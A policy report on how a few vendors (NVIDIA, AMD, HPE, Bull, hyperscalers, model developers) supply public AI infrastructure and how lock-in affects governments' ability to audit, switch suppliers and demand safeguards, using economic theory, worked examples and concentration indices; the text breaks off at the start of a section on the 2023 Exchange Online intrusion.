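# Vendor concentration in public AI infrastructure and its effect on independent oversight

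## What is public AI infrastructure, and who supplies it?

Public AI infrastructure is the set of computing systems, cloud services and AI models that a state owns, funds or rents for public purposes. It includes the supercomputers that national laboratories use to simulate nuclear weapons and the climate, the publicly funded clusters that universities and start-ups use to train AI, the rented servers that run tax and benefit systems, and the AI models that civil servants consult. Governments make very little of this themselves. Two American companies, NVIDIA and AMD, design most of the accelerator chips. Firms such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) assemble the machines, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the rented cloud, and a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the models.

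Vendor concentration is the extent to which a few sellers account for a market or for one buyer's purchases. The usual concern is price, but governments must also supervise the systems they use. Someone must be able to check how a system works, replace a supplier that fails and insist on safeguards. Dependence on a few firms may weaken those abilities. It may also help in some ways, since a large supplier can afford security staff and documentation that a small one cannot, and an inspector can monitor three companies more easily than thirty.

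A narrower term, "public compute", is common in policy writing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses it for government-funded schemes that give particular groups access to computing power. The term covers a university's hours on a national supercomputer but not a tax office's cloud contract. In this report, public AI infrastructure includes both because the same few companies supply them.

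### The layers, from the chip up

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. In March 2026 it signed a contract for HammerHAI, an AI machine for Stuttgart. HammerHAI is a convenient example because EuroHPC JU (2026) published its main components.

An accelerator is the chip that does most of the arithmetic when an AI model is trained or used. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and suit AI because they perform thousands of simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor, the CPU, handles everything else. NVIDIA supplies HammerHAI's CPUs, most of its accelerators, and the network that connects them. One partition will use accelerators from Axelera AI, a Dutch company. NVIDIA and AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. *Promoting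 Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper by Eyre, points out that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced chips.

Firmware is the low-level software inside a chip or device. The maker usually writes it and signs it cryptographically, so that the hardware will run only the maker's version. The system software runs on top of the firmware and consists of the operating system, the drivers and the libraries through which programs use the accelerator. The best-known library is NVIDIA's CUDA. Davies and Vipra note that NVIDIA's GPUs require it, and a laboratory with years of CUDA programs has to adapt and retest them before switching to another maker's chips.

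The integrator assembles chips, network, storage and software into a working system and is responsible for delivering it. HammerHAI's integrator is HPE, which won a tender that opened in April 2025. HPE will also supply the control software, which the operators use to allocate computing time, set rules and manage jobs. A buyer who later wanted a different integrator would therefore have to consider the control software as well as the warranty.

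A cloud service rents out computing over the internet. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They buy many of the same accelerators, design some of their own, and often act as their own integrators. Customers get an account and never see the machines. The term "public cloud" means a cloud open to any paying customer, not a publicly owned one.

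The top layer is the AI model, the trained program that produces text, code, images or decisions. A department can reach a model through the developer's own service or through a hyperscaler that resells it. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the department can also run a copy on hardware it controls. Departments often buy through another firm. Eyre observes that consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture sell AI services to US agencies while three cloud companies provide nearly all the underlying computing. The consultancy is then the prime contractor, meaning it holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers, and the agency may have no contract with the company it really depends on.

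### Owned, shared and rented

The same accelerator gives a state different rights depending on how the state came by it.

HammerHAI is the simplest arrangement. Its €55 million budget covers purchase, installation and maintenance. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg pay the rest. A public computing centre will run the machine, and public bodies decide who may use it. They have physical access to the machine and can keep it running after the supplier loses interest in it, at least until spare parts and security updates run out. But owning the hardware does not give them ownership of the firmware or the right to read its source code.

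A state can also share a machine with its supplier, with both contributing money or equipment and getting something in return. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced nine new supercomputers with HPE, NVIDIA, AMD and Oracle as partners. Zhang (2025) noted in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* that the announcements gave no figure for the companies' share of the cost. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell what the companies receive in exchange.

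Most departments are used to renting computing. The state pays for what it uses, owns nothing and has only the rights given by the contract and general law. Britain has preferred renting for more than a decade. A post on the government's technology blog, *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!* (2025), restates the rule that public bodies should make public cloud their first choice. India's IndiaAI programme offers vouchers for commercial computing, which are an indirect form of renting. Davies and Vipra consider vouchers useful for supporting small firms and researchers, but warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the incumbents and do nothing about dependence further down the supply chain.

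### Three powers, and who holds them

Three powers of a state matter for oversight.

The power to audit is the ability to find out how a system works and whether the supplier has kept its promises. It usually depends on an audit right, a contractual or legal entitlement to inspect a supplier's records, code, logs or premises. Inspectors also need the skill to understand what they find, and the right must cover any subcontractor that holds evidence.

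A buyer has the power to switch if it can move to another supplier at a bearable cost. Economists call everything the buyer must spend or lose in the move its switching cost, which includes new equipment, rewritten software, retraining, and months of running two systems side by side. A buyer is locked in when this cost keeps it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The traditional protection against lock-in is a second source, another supplier that can provide the same product or a working substitute.

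The power to demand features is the ability to make a supplier build something it would not otherwise offer. Such features could include a full log of a model's actions, a way for an official to stop a model in the middle of a task, or a way to prove which firmware a chip runs.

A government can hold these powers at one layer but not at the next. A ministry that reaches several models through one cloud account may be able to replace a model within weeks but need years to replace the cloud provider. The German auditors could presumably inspect HammerHAI's contract, invoices and usage records easily, but not NVIDIA's firmware.

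It also matters who in the government is asking. The purchasing department wants a system that works, on time and within budget. Once it has chosen a supplier, a damaging audit reflects on its own judgement, and a change of supplier disrupts its own programme. It may accept weak audit terms in return for a lower price, because the loss falls mostly on somebody else. That somebody is the independent overseer, a body outside both the supplier and the purchasing department that checks the system. The main kinds are these:

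- Audit offices, such as the UK's National Audit Office, the US Government Accountability Office and the European Court of Auditors. They examine spending and performance and publish their reports. What they can demand from a private supplier depends on statute and often on the contract.
- Legislatures, whose committees question ministers and company executives and whose votes fund the purchase.
- Regulators, including competition and data protection authorities. Their powers come from statute and reach the supplier directly, whatever the contract provides.
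- AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The British institute is itself part of a government department, and such institutes often rely on developers' cooperation for early access, so their independence is a matter of degree.

US inspectors general are a borderline case: they work inside a department but report to Congress as well as to its head.

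EuroHPC JU is a buyer of AI infrastructure, despite its public character. According to its *High-Performance Computing* (2026), its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, all of them industry associations. Having industry associations on the board may be sensible for a body that also funds research into European chips, but it makes outside scrutiny more necessary.

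Overseers also depend on the infrastructure because they need accelerators to test AI models. Davies and Vipra consider publicly owned AI clusters well suited to AI safety research, among other purposes. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) asks whether universities and public-interest researchers keep enough computing capacity to test companies' claims without relying on those companies.

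### Who supplies each layer

The best public evidence on chips and integrators is the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large system of equations (the Linpack test). Entry is voluntary. Zhang notes that China has stopped submitting results for some of its best machines, and cloud companies enter only a small share of their machines.

NVIDIA counted its technology in 81% of the systems on this list in June 2026, or more than 400 of the 500, and in 90% of the new ones. That count covers more than accelerators, since TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists only 276 systems with accelerators from any maker. Well over a hundred of NVIDIA's systems must therefore qualify through another product, presumably its networking equipment, which NVIDIA found in 376 of the 500. Of the 276 accelerated systems, 107 use NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 62 use its older Ampere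 chips, so those two generations alone account for 61%. AMD's Instinct accelerators are in 32, or 12%.

Roach (2026) reported AMD's share of the November list in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The figures for AMD and NVIDIA add up to more than 100% because some machines count for both. Capella, at the Technical University of Dresden, for example, has AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators.

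Individual public fleets differ from the world list, and from each other, in who supplies them. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, listed four US Energy Department machines in the top twenty in June. El Capitan, Frontier and Tuolumne use AMD accelerators and Aurora uses Intel's, so none of the four uses NVIDIA's. The department's 2025 orders are more mixed. The two machines for Oak Ridge come from AMD and HPE, and one of them, Lux, entered the November list at number 14. Los Alamos is getting two machines from HPE and NVIDIA, and Argonne is working with NVIDIA and Oracle. Britain's fastest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is an HPE system with NVIDIA chips and ranked 13th in June.

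NVIDIA is well ahead in Europe. EuroHPC JU lists eleven operating supercomputers, of which only LUMI, in Finland, has AMD accelerators. A twelfth, Alice Recoque in France, will also have them. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that 35 supercomputers with its technology were in development across Europe, and that it was powering over 90% of the continent's "AI factory buildout". AI factories are the EU's public computing centres for AI developers. There are 19 so far, and investment in them and the rest of EuroHPC's supercomputing totals about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. NVIDIA's figures are self-reported and mix machines already running with machines only announced, but the EU's list of its own machines gives little reason to doubt that NVIDIA leads.

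There are few integrators. HPE built the American and British machines just named, although the official list gives Intel as the manufacturer of Aurora, which uses HPE's Cray EX design. News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World's Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems* includes Aurora in its count, while the TOP500 lists five under HPE. HPE's main rival in Europe is the French firm Bull, which some documents list as Eviden or Atos. Bull built JUPITER in Germany, the first European machine to pass an exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second. Dell has one machine in the June top twenty, built for the cloud company Core42.

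Britain has the most detailed figures on rented cloud. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), drawing on a Computer Weekly analysis, reported that 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. The public sector paid major technology suppliers £17.7 billion, of which £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. The Ministry of Defence spent the most, at £1.09 billion, followed by the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, at £1.01 billion.

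The government's own figure is far lower. Another post on its technology blog, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), cites an official review that found spending of more than £1 billion a year on cloud. By the other count, the Ministry of Defence alone would reach that amount. The two figures probably measure different things, so both could be right. Microsoft sells office software as well as cloud, and resellers sell almost anything, so £9.9 billion is better read as money paid to these companies and their sales channels than as spending on cloud. Readers have to guess at the difference, which is a small problem for oversight.

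AI models have no equivalent of the TOP500. Prices change quickly, departments often buy a model as one feature of a larger software package, and the spending is hidden within the cloud or consultancy contract. Eyre adds that the layers are financially linked, with Microsoft close to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities commonly summarise market shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The recipe is to take each supplier's percentage share, square it and add up the squares:

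HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 80%, 15% and 5% of a market, the index is 80² + 15² + 5² = 6,650. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight, so the leader here contributes 96% of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms with the same score, which is about one and a half in this case. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

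The same calculation can be done for a single buyer's purchases. EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) gives the builder and Linpack speed of the six largest machines in the European fleet. Their speeds in petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) are 1,000 for JUPITER, 379.7 for LUMI, 241.2 for Leonardo, 175.3 for the accelerated part of MareNostrum 5, 85.7 for DAEDALUS and 66.8 for Arrhenius, for a total of 1,948.7. Bull built JUPITER, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, and HPE built the other three. All except LUMI use NVIDIA accelerators.

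| EuroHPC's six largest machines, June 2026 | Share of machines | HHI | Share of capacity | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator maker | NVIDIA 83.3%, AMD 16.7% | 7,222 | NVIDIA 80.5%, AMD 19.5% | about 6,860 |
| Integrator | Bull 50%, HPE 50% | 5,000 | Bull 72.7%, HPE 27.3% | about 6,030 |

Chip supply looks slightly less concentrated when measured by capacity instead of number of machines, because the one AMD machine is large. Integration looks much more concentrated, because JUPITER alone accounts for half the fleet's capacity. Europe has two integrators that are evenly matched by number of machines, but one of them supplied nearly three quarters of the capacity.

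The choice of machines matters as much. The other five operating computers are small, each ranking 190th or lower in the world, and any accelerators they have are made by NVIDIA. Including them barely changes the capacity figures, but it gives NVIDIA ten of the eleven machines and raises the chip index based on machine count to 8,347. A single order can also lower chip concentration. If Alice Recoque reaches its planned exaflop with AMD chips in a Bull system, and nothing else changes, the capacity index for chips will fall to about 5,020, but the index for integrators will rise to about 7,040 because Europe will rely more on Bull.

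In the American case the answer turns on a label. Take the four Energy Department machines in the top twenty and count Aurora as Intel's, as the official list does: the integrator index by machines is 6,250. Count it as HPE's and the index is 10,000, a monopoly. (The department owns other machines further down the list, so neither number describes its whole fleet.)

Linpack, the table's measure of capacity, uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI mostly does not. On a companion test that allows lower precision, JUPITER runs 7.9 times as fast as it does on Linpack and LUMI 6.2 times as fast, according to the TOP500. An index based on AI performance would therefore give NVIDIA a larger share of the two machines' combined capacity than the table does.

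### What the shares leave out

All these shares describe the stock of installed machines, which changes slowly. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever. A supplier can therefore dominate this year's orders long before the list reflects it. NVIDIA's share was 90% among June's new systems and 81% across the whole list, which suggests that the list understates its share of recent orders.

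Market shares at one layer can also conceal dependence at another. Marciniak points out that a buyer may have a choice of several AI models that all rely on the same cloud provider or the same accelerators. The same is true of integrators. NVIDIA (2026) named five manufacturers, Bull, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE and Supermicro, that are building supercomputers around its Vera Rubin platform. Competition among the five for a government contract could make a real difference to price and service, but the government would get NVIDIA's chips whoever won. Buying from AMD as well would reduce dependence on NVIDIA, but not on TSMC, which manufactures chips for both. There is hardly a firmware market to measure, because each accelerator comes with its maker's firmware. A fleet with chips from two makers therefore has two separate firmware monopolies.

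Suppliers at the same layer are not always substitutes. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* mapped the outward-facing internet connections of 19 British government departments and 10 local councils, using public records of domain names and address ownership. It found 466 connections to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to AWS. These three control the vast majority of the external connections, but not of all connections, because 1,894 of the 2,823 surveyed led to government or local infrastructure. The Next Web's report of their share omits this distinction. More importantly, Microsoft's connections carry traffic and manage staff identities, while Google's mostly verify domains and log people in. A department with contracts at both therefore has no backup supplier, because the two do different jobs.

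The index is least informative about small suppliers. In the worked example, the firm with 5% of the market adds only 25 points to a total of 6,650. But if that firm makes the only switch that fits the network, its failure stops the machine just as the failure of the firm with 80% would. Computer Weekly's survey offers a modest real example. It found Mimecast, a company that filters email for malicious messages, at four of the 29 public bodies, and Proofpoint, which does the same work, at two. Neither would appear in any table of government technology spending, but if a body routes all its incoming mail through one of them and that filter fails, it receives no mail until its staff set up another route.

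## Why would dependence on one supplier weaken a government's oversight?

Market shares describe the choice a government has before it buys. Economists who study long contracts examine what happens after the buyer has adapted its staff, software and buildings to one supplier. Their theories were developed from cases involving coal, machine parts and prisons, and most are about price. They also apply to oversight, because a buyer has to bargain for audit access and safety features too.

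### How many bidders become one

The economist Williamson (1979) argued in *Transaction-Cost Economics* that ordinary markets handle some purchases badly because some investments pay off only with one partner. A manufacturer that has designed its product around one firm's component cannot switch suppliers as quickly as a buyer of standard steel can. The supplier will struggle to find another customer if it bought special machinery to make the component. Many firms may compete for the first contract, but once these investments exist, the buyer and supplier depend on each other in a "bilateral monopoly".

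Skills can tie a buyer to a supplier as firmly as machines can. Williamson borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a factory in Hungary fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb on an imported machine, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. The Hungarian factory lacked the know-how to use its equipment. A laboratory that moves its programs off NVIDIA's CUDA has a milder version of the same problem.

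Williamson's *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), his Nobel lecture, adds that some of this dependence is evident when the parties sign the contract and some develops as they work together. Competition can therefore be weak both during the contract and at renewal. A government may run a proper second tender, receive several bids and still have only one practical choice of supplier. Williamson also notes that the buyer can limit this dependence by asking for a more standard product, usually at some loss of performance.

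### What the contract leaves out

Dependence on one supplier does harm mainly because a contract cannot settle everything in advance. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains why with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract for coal of a certain quality. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract does not mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine may be within its rights to deliver it, and can demand a high price for anything better because hauling coal from another mine would be expensive. This is hold-up, a supplier's use of a buyer's dependence to extract better terms after the contract is signed.

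A supplier's strength comes from what Oliver Hart calls residual control rights, the owner's right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A ministry might sign a cloud contract entitling it to "system logs" and later begin running AI agents on the service. Its auditors would then want a record of every step an agent took, which the clause does not clearly cover. The supplier controls the machines, so it would decide whether to provide that record.

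A buyer can anticipate the risk of depending on one supplier. Hart's power plant might choose a site between several mines, despite higher transport costs, or buy the mine it would otherwise depend on. Buying the mine works less well if its manager is irreplaceable, because she can then demand better terms as an employee. Similarly, a state that owns a supercomputer but cannot rewrite its firmware still depends on the vendor.

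Hart and Williamson differ over what happens once the gap in the contract comes to light. In Hart's formal models, both sides see what is missing and strike an efficient bargain, so the plant gets its cleaner coal but overpays. The harm comes earlier, when a buyer that fears hold-up avoids a useful investment. Williamson expects the bargaining itself to go wrong. The parties haggle over each change, and sometimes neither proposes one because the other side would take the gain. A locked-in government would therefore get its audit logs but overpay for them if Hart is right, and might never ask for them if Williamson is.

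Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied incomplete contracts to public services, with prisons as their main case. In their model a contractor can put effort into cutting costs, and the cuts reduce quality in ways the contract does not forbid. Let e be that effort, c(e) the saving and b(e) the damage to quality, all in money. The best result for everyone together is to stop where the last pound of effort brings in a pound of saving after subtracting the damage:

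c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor keeps the saving and does not bear the damage, so it continues to the point where

c′(e) = 1

Suppose a cloud supplier could save £1 million in storage by keeping logs for thirty days instead of two years. The change would require £0.5 million of engineering, and the lost evidence is worth £0.8 million to the state. The supplier would gain £0.5 million, but the supplier and the state together would lose £0.3 million. If the contract requires only "adequate" logs, the supplier will make the change.

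In the same model, however, contractors usually have stronger reasons than public employees to improve quality, since an employee needs permission for any change and the government can replace him once it knows his idea. Costs are always lower under a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues also assume that the government has no other contractor to turn to. They note that with several similar contractors, it could punish bad work by switching.

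### What a switching cost is worth

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat with a new seller. In the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), two equally efficient firms compete twice for one customer. The second time, the incumbent can charge just under its rival's cost plus the customer's switching cost and still keep the customer.

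Suppose a department pays its current supplier £100 million a year and is planning the next four years. A rival offers the same service for £90 million a year, but switching would cost a one-off £60 million.

Staying: 4 × £100m = £400m

Leaving: 4 × £90m + £60m = £420m

Leaving costs £20 million more than staying, although the rival is cheaper in every year. If the department asks for better audit terms, which the rival would grant and the department values at £15 million, the incumbent can refuse without losing the contract. It can also refuse any other terms worth up to £20 million to the department. If portable data and software cut the switching cost to £20 million, leaving would cost £380 million, which is £20 million less than staying. The incumbent would then have to concede at least that much in price or terms to keep the contract.

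The incumbent's room to refuse is the switching cost minus the rival's total saving over the years the buyer plans for. If switching costs £60 million and the rival saves £10 million a year, that room is £40 million over two years, £20 million over four, and nothing over six. A minister who expects to be gone in two years therefore gives the supplier twice as much room as one who plans for four.

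Whether a government changes supplier also depends on whose valuation of the audit terms counts. Suppose the terms are worth £30 million to the public, through waste and harm avoided, but only £5 million to the department that signs the contract. If moving costs £20 million, the public would gain £10 million on balance, but the department would lose £15 million and so would stay.

Suppliers competing for the first contract may offer a discount that compensates the buyer in advance for higher prices later. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, both firms foresee the later profit and bid below cost by exactly that amount, so the buyer pays the same in total as it would without switching costs. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. He doubts that the discount usually offsets the later markup, and switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, but he concedes that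 there was little convincing empirical evidence and only limited laboratory evidence.

An early discount is even poorer compensation for lost oversight. The purchasing department saves money in the first year, but the auditor who finds logs missing in the fourth year cannot use a refund to recreate them.

Some direct evidence supports the first half of the argument, that public buyers stay with their supplier. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of US federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies were likely to buy again from the incumbent, even after Greenstein controlled for other factors that might have made the incumbent the better match. The study does not show whether the agencies lost any ability to inspect what they had bought.

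### Leaving and complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A supplier learns from exit that something is wrong, but little about what. It learns more from voice, though complaining takes the customer time and effort. Voice works better when the customer might leave, because the supplier then listens more carefully. An audit is an organised form of voice, and a government locked in to one supplier cannot back it with a threat to leave.

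Hirschman also described the reverse, where the option of leaving weakens complaints. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about service moved to the lorries, public money covered the railways' losses, and few people with any influence were left to complain. A captive customer has more reason to complain, and a government can do so more forcefully than a freight customer because it can hold hearings, publish audits and pass laws. Lock-in might therefore strengthen oversight if the government is willing to use these powers on a supplier it cannot leave.

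### A model of compliance on paper

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (July 2026), Burnat and Davidson built a formal model of how lock-in could weaken safety while the compliance paperwork stays in order. The model has a supplier, a buyer and a regulator whose rules are fixed from the start. One rule sets the minimum auditability a product needs before anyone may buy it.

The supplier moves first. It chooses how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on mitigation, the work that actually reduces harm. The buyer sees both choices, buys if the system meets the floor, and decides how closely to monitor it. Then harm either happens or does not. The regulator can penalise the supplier only if usable evidence emerges, and that is a matter of chance. The probability is

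p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where t is auditability, m is monitoring, and α and β measure how much evidence each produces. A buyer may know perfectly well that a supplier's safeguards are thin and still have nothing that a regulator could use.

Monitoring costs money, and the buyer does it because evidence helps it recover part of its losses. Burnat and Davidson assume that the recoverable share is δ/(1 + s), where s is the switching cost and δ is the share the buyer could recover if switching were free. A buyer that depends on one supplier therefore gains less from evidence, so it monitors less and finds less. The supplier then expects fewer penalties and spends less on mitigation. It keeps auditability at the required minimum throughout, because exceeding it would cost money and expose the supplier to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the supplier meets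 the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

Their threshold result starts from a supplier that nobody monitors and no independent auditor visits. Its mitigation would be

(penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (1 − exp(−α × floor))

If mitigation is below the socially best level, proxy compliance is certain above some switching cost. Another theorem is that enough independent auditing raises mitigation to the best level, however locked in the buyer is.

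The worked example begins with a 60% risk of harm if the supplier does nothing. With a switching cost of 9 (on the model's own scale) and no independent audit, the risk is 37%. Lowering the switching cost to 1 reduces it to 27%. Adding a strong independent audit then brings it to zero, and would do so even if the switching cost were still 9. Solving the same equations with a switching cost of zero and no audit still gives a risk of about 21%. In this example, lock-in worsens an existing problem that free movement between suppliers would not solve.

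That result assumes that dependence on the supplier cannot reduce the independent audit in Burnat and Davidson's model, though they warn that a captured or ceremonial auditor would contribute little. They also describe the model as static and limited to one supplier, with no competition and no reputation built up over repeated dealings, and they did not fit the numbers to any real market.

### Three channels that the price model omits

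The bargaining example treats the switching cost as fixed, but the part that comes from lost skills tends to grow. When a supplier runs a service, the department's engineers leave or retrain on the supplier's tools. After some years, the department may have nobody who can estimate what a move would cost. It may also be unable to use its audit right because nobody can interpret the logs. Marciniak points out that the relevant data, documentation and technical expertise are often spread over several layers of contracts, which makes an automated decision harder to contest.

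Officials may also hesitate to expose a supplier they cannot replace. A report of a serious fault normally leads to a repair or a new supplier. If neither is available, the report embarrasses the official publicly and damages relations with a company the department still needs. Williamson saw a benefit in close relationships, because people who have dealt with each other for years come to trust each other, and some will refuse to help their own organisation exploit the letter of a contract. The same closeness could keep an official quiet about a fault. Hart and colleagues mention politicians too lazy or unmotivated to supervise contractors or enforce important terms, and they observe that contracting out then locks the government into the bad arrangement. These works do not measure how common any of this is.

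The third channel is the overseer's own dependence on the supplier. An audit office may keep its working papers on the cloud service it is examining, and a safety institute may test a model through access that the developer can withdraw. Marciniak's worry about universities that lack their own computing capacity applies to these bodies too, though his review does not estimate the effect. The safety institute's dependence is probably more serious, because a developer that gave it less time with its next model might not have to explain why, whereas a cloud company that cut off an audit office's files would be publicly breaking a contract. If this channel is strong, it undermines the remedy on which Burnat and Davidson's theorem relies.

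### When the effect should disappear

A supplier that wants the next contract, or contracts with other governments, has a reason to behave well under its current one. Concern for its reputation discourages faults that other buyers hear about, such as outages and late deliveries. It should do much less to discourage the supplier from refusing audit access, because refusing also withholds the information that would damage its reputation.

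Repeat business also helps because, Williamson argued, only regular dealings justify the cost of special arrangements for settling disputes, such as a standing joint committee. A supplier can also depend on its government customer. A shipyard that builds only warships, for example, needs the navy as much as the navy needs it. NVIDIA and the hyperscalers sell mainly to private customers, so most governments cannot count on such mutual dependence.

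The £100 million example assumes that the incumbent sets the final terms, so £20 million is the most it can refuse, not a forecast of what it will. Suppose the incumbent spends £320 million to earn its £400 million. If the relationship ends, the buyer loses £20 million and the incumbent loses £80 million. Hart and colleagues assume that the two parties split the gains equally, which would give each side £50 million and require the incumbent to hand back £30 million. A very large buyer has the best chance of a split like that because its departure would hurt the supplier's whole business. It can also pay to keep a second supplier in business, as defence ministries have tried to do. Unlike a coal buyer, a state can also legislate, which may be easier when there are only a few firms to regulate.

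Uniform terms give small buyers some protection. Klemperer notes that hold-up is clearest where the seller negotiates each price individually, and that a seller with one price for everybody has to keep it low enough to attract new customers. A town council on a cloud company's standard terms may therefore be safer from hold-up than a ministry that negotiates its own contract, but the council will get no special audit rights.

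### What the cases should show

Williamson quoted a critic's complaint that "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs". By 2006, researchers had run more than 800 tests of his transaction cost theory, with broadly favourable results, but those tests mostly concerned how firms organise their supply. Predictions about public oversight therefore need to be specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong.

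| Channel | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up and switching costs | Audit and safety terms get worse or dearer after the award, and improve when moving becomes cheaper | A supplier freely grants new terms to a buyer that plainly cannot leave |
| Incomplete contracts | Shortfalls appear in what the contract left vague, such as logs and documentation, more than in measured speed or uptime | Measured and unmeasured features suffer equally |
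| Proxy compliance | Paperwork stays complete as lock-in grows while safeguards weaken, and outside testing narrows the gap | Systems sold to captive buyers do as well in outside tests as others |
| Lost expertise | Departments leave their audit rights unused, and use them less the longer they depend on the supplier | Long-dependent departments find faults on their own |
| Reluctant officials | Outsiders reveal the faults, and penalties seldom follow | Purchasing departments publish faults and penalise sole suppliers |
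| Dependent overseers | Overseers with their own access and computing power report more faults, and critics lose access | Dependent and independent overseers report alike |
| Voice without exit | Captive governments complain harder and get results | Complaints achieve little until a rival becomes available |

A government's decision to stay with its supplier does not prove that dependence has weakened its oversight. Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if nobody can describe a feasible alternative that would still be better after the cost of switching, and by that test many locked-in departments are right to stay. Comparisons between departments can also mislead, because the systems that are hardest to replace are often the riskiest. It is more informative to follow one buyer before and after its ability to switch suppliers changes.

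When few faults are published, it is hard to know why. The cause could be lost expertise, reluctant officials or dependent overseers, but it could also be that the supplier does its job well. The best chance of telling these explanations apart comes when an event such as a security breach, a lawsuit or a sudden break with the supplier makes the facts public.

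## Can a government audit systems that its supplier controls?

An auditor may ask for anything from an invoice to a tour of the data centre. The more intrusive the request, the more likely that only the supplier can grant it. The table lists the main kinds of evidence from least to most intrusive, and who usually holds each.

| Evidence | Machine the state owns | Rented cloud service | Hosted AI model |
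|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and spending records | Purchasing department | Purchasing department, or a reseller | Purchasing department, often within a larger software contract |
| Usage logs | Public computing centre | Cloud provider, which passes on what the licence covers | Developer or reselling cloud company; the department has what it saved |
| Configuration | Computing centre and integrator | Customer for accounts and permissions, provider for everything below | Developer, including the model version, filters and standing instructions |
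| Source code and firmware | Chip maker and integrator | Provider and its suppliers | Developer and its cloud provider |
| Model weights | The state, if it trained the model or downloaded open weights | The same, on rented machines | Developer |
| Staff and premises | Computing centre, except for the vendor's engineers | Provider and its subcontractors | Developer and its cloud provider |

Contract records show what the state paid for, logs show who used a system and what they did, and the configuration shows which safeguards were on. An auditor needs the source code and firmware to find out whether those safeguards work as the supplier describes. An evaluator who has a model's weights can run it privately and study its internal workings as well as its answers. Auditors can use interviews and visits to check whether the paperwork is accurate. A department that uses a hosted model may hold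 only the invoice and its own copies of the questions and answers.

### What a public register shows

Even contract records can lack detail. Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the answers in fields such as developer, status and data sources, and coded the written descriptions for what each entry said, or left out, about the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher did the first round of coding and settled doubtful cases with the other three. The team did not calculate how often coders agreed, so its counts are more reliable than its interpretations.

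Departments built 43.3% of the systems themselves and outside vendors built 38.1%. Microsoft accounts for 46 systems, roughly three in ten of the vendor-built ones. About a quarter of all entries do not specify the system's data practices. Das and colleagues found minimal detail about data sources and users for some vendor-built products, such as the Canadian Grain Commission's security tool, Darktrace. They accept that some of the vagueness may be deliberate, to protect security.

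The government's form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the contract's value, the cloud provider, the underlying model or the department's right to inspect the system. A chatbot that officials built on a company's language model could therefore count as in-house. A reader can learn that Microsoft is a large supplier, but not how hard the company would be to audit or replace. The government designed the form and could add the missing fields, so supplier power has little to do with these gaps.

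### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese state read the email of senior American officials. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the US government until the Trump administration disbanded it.

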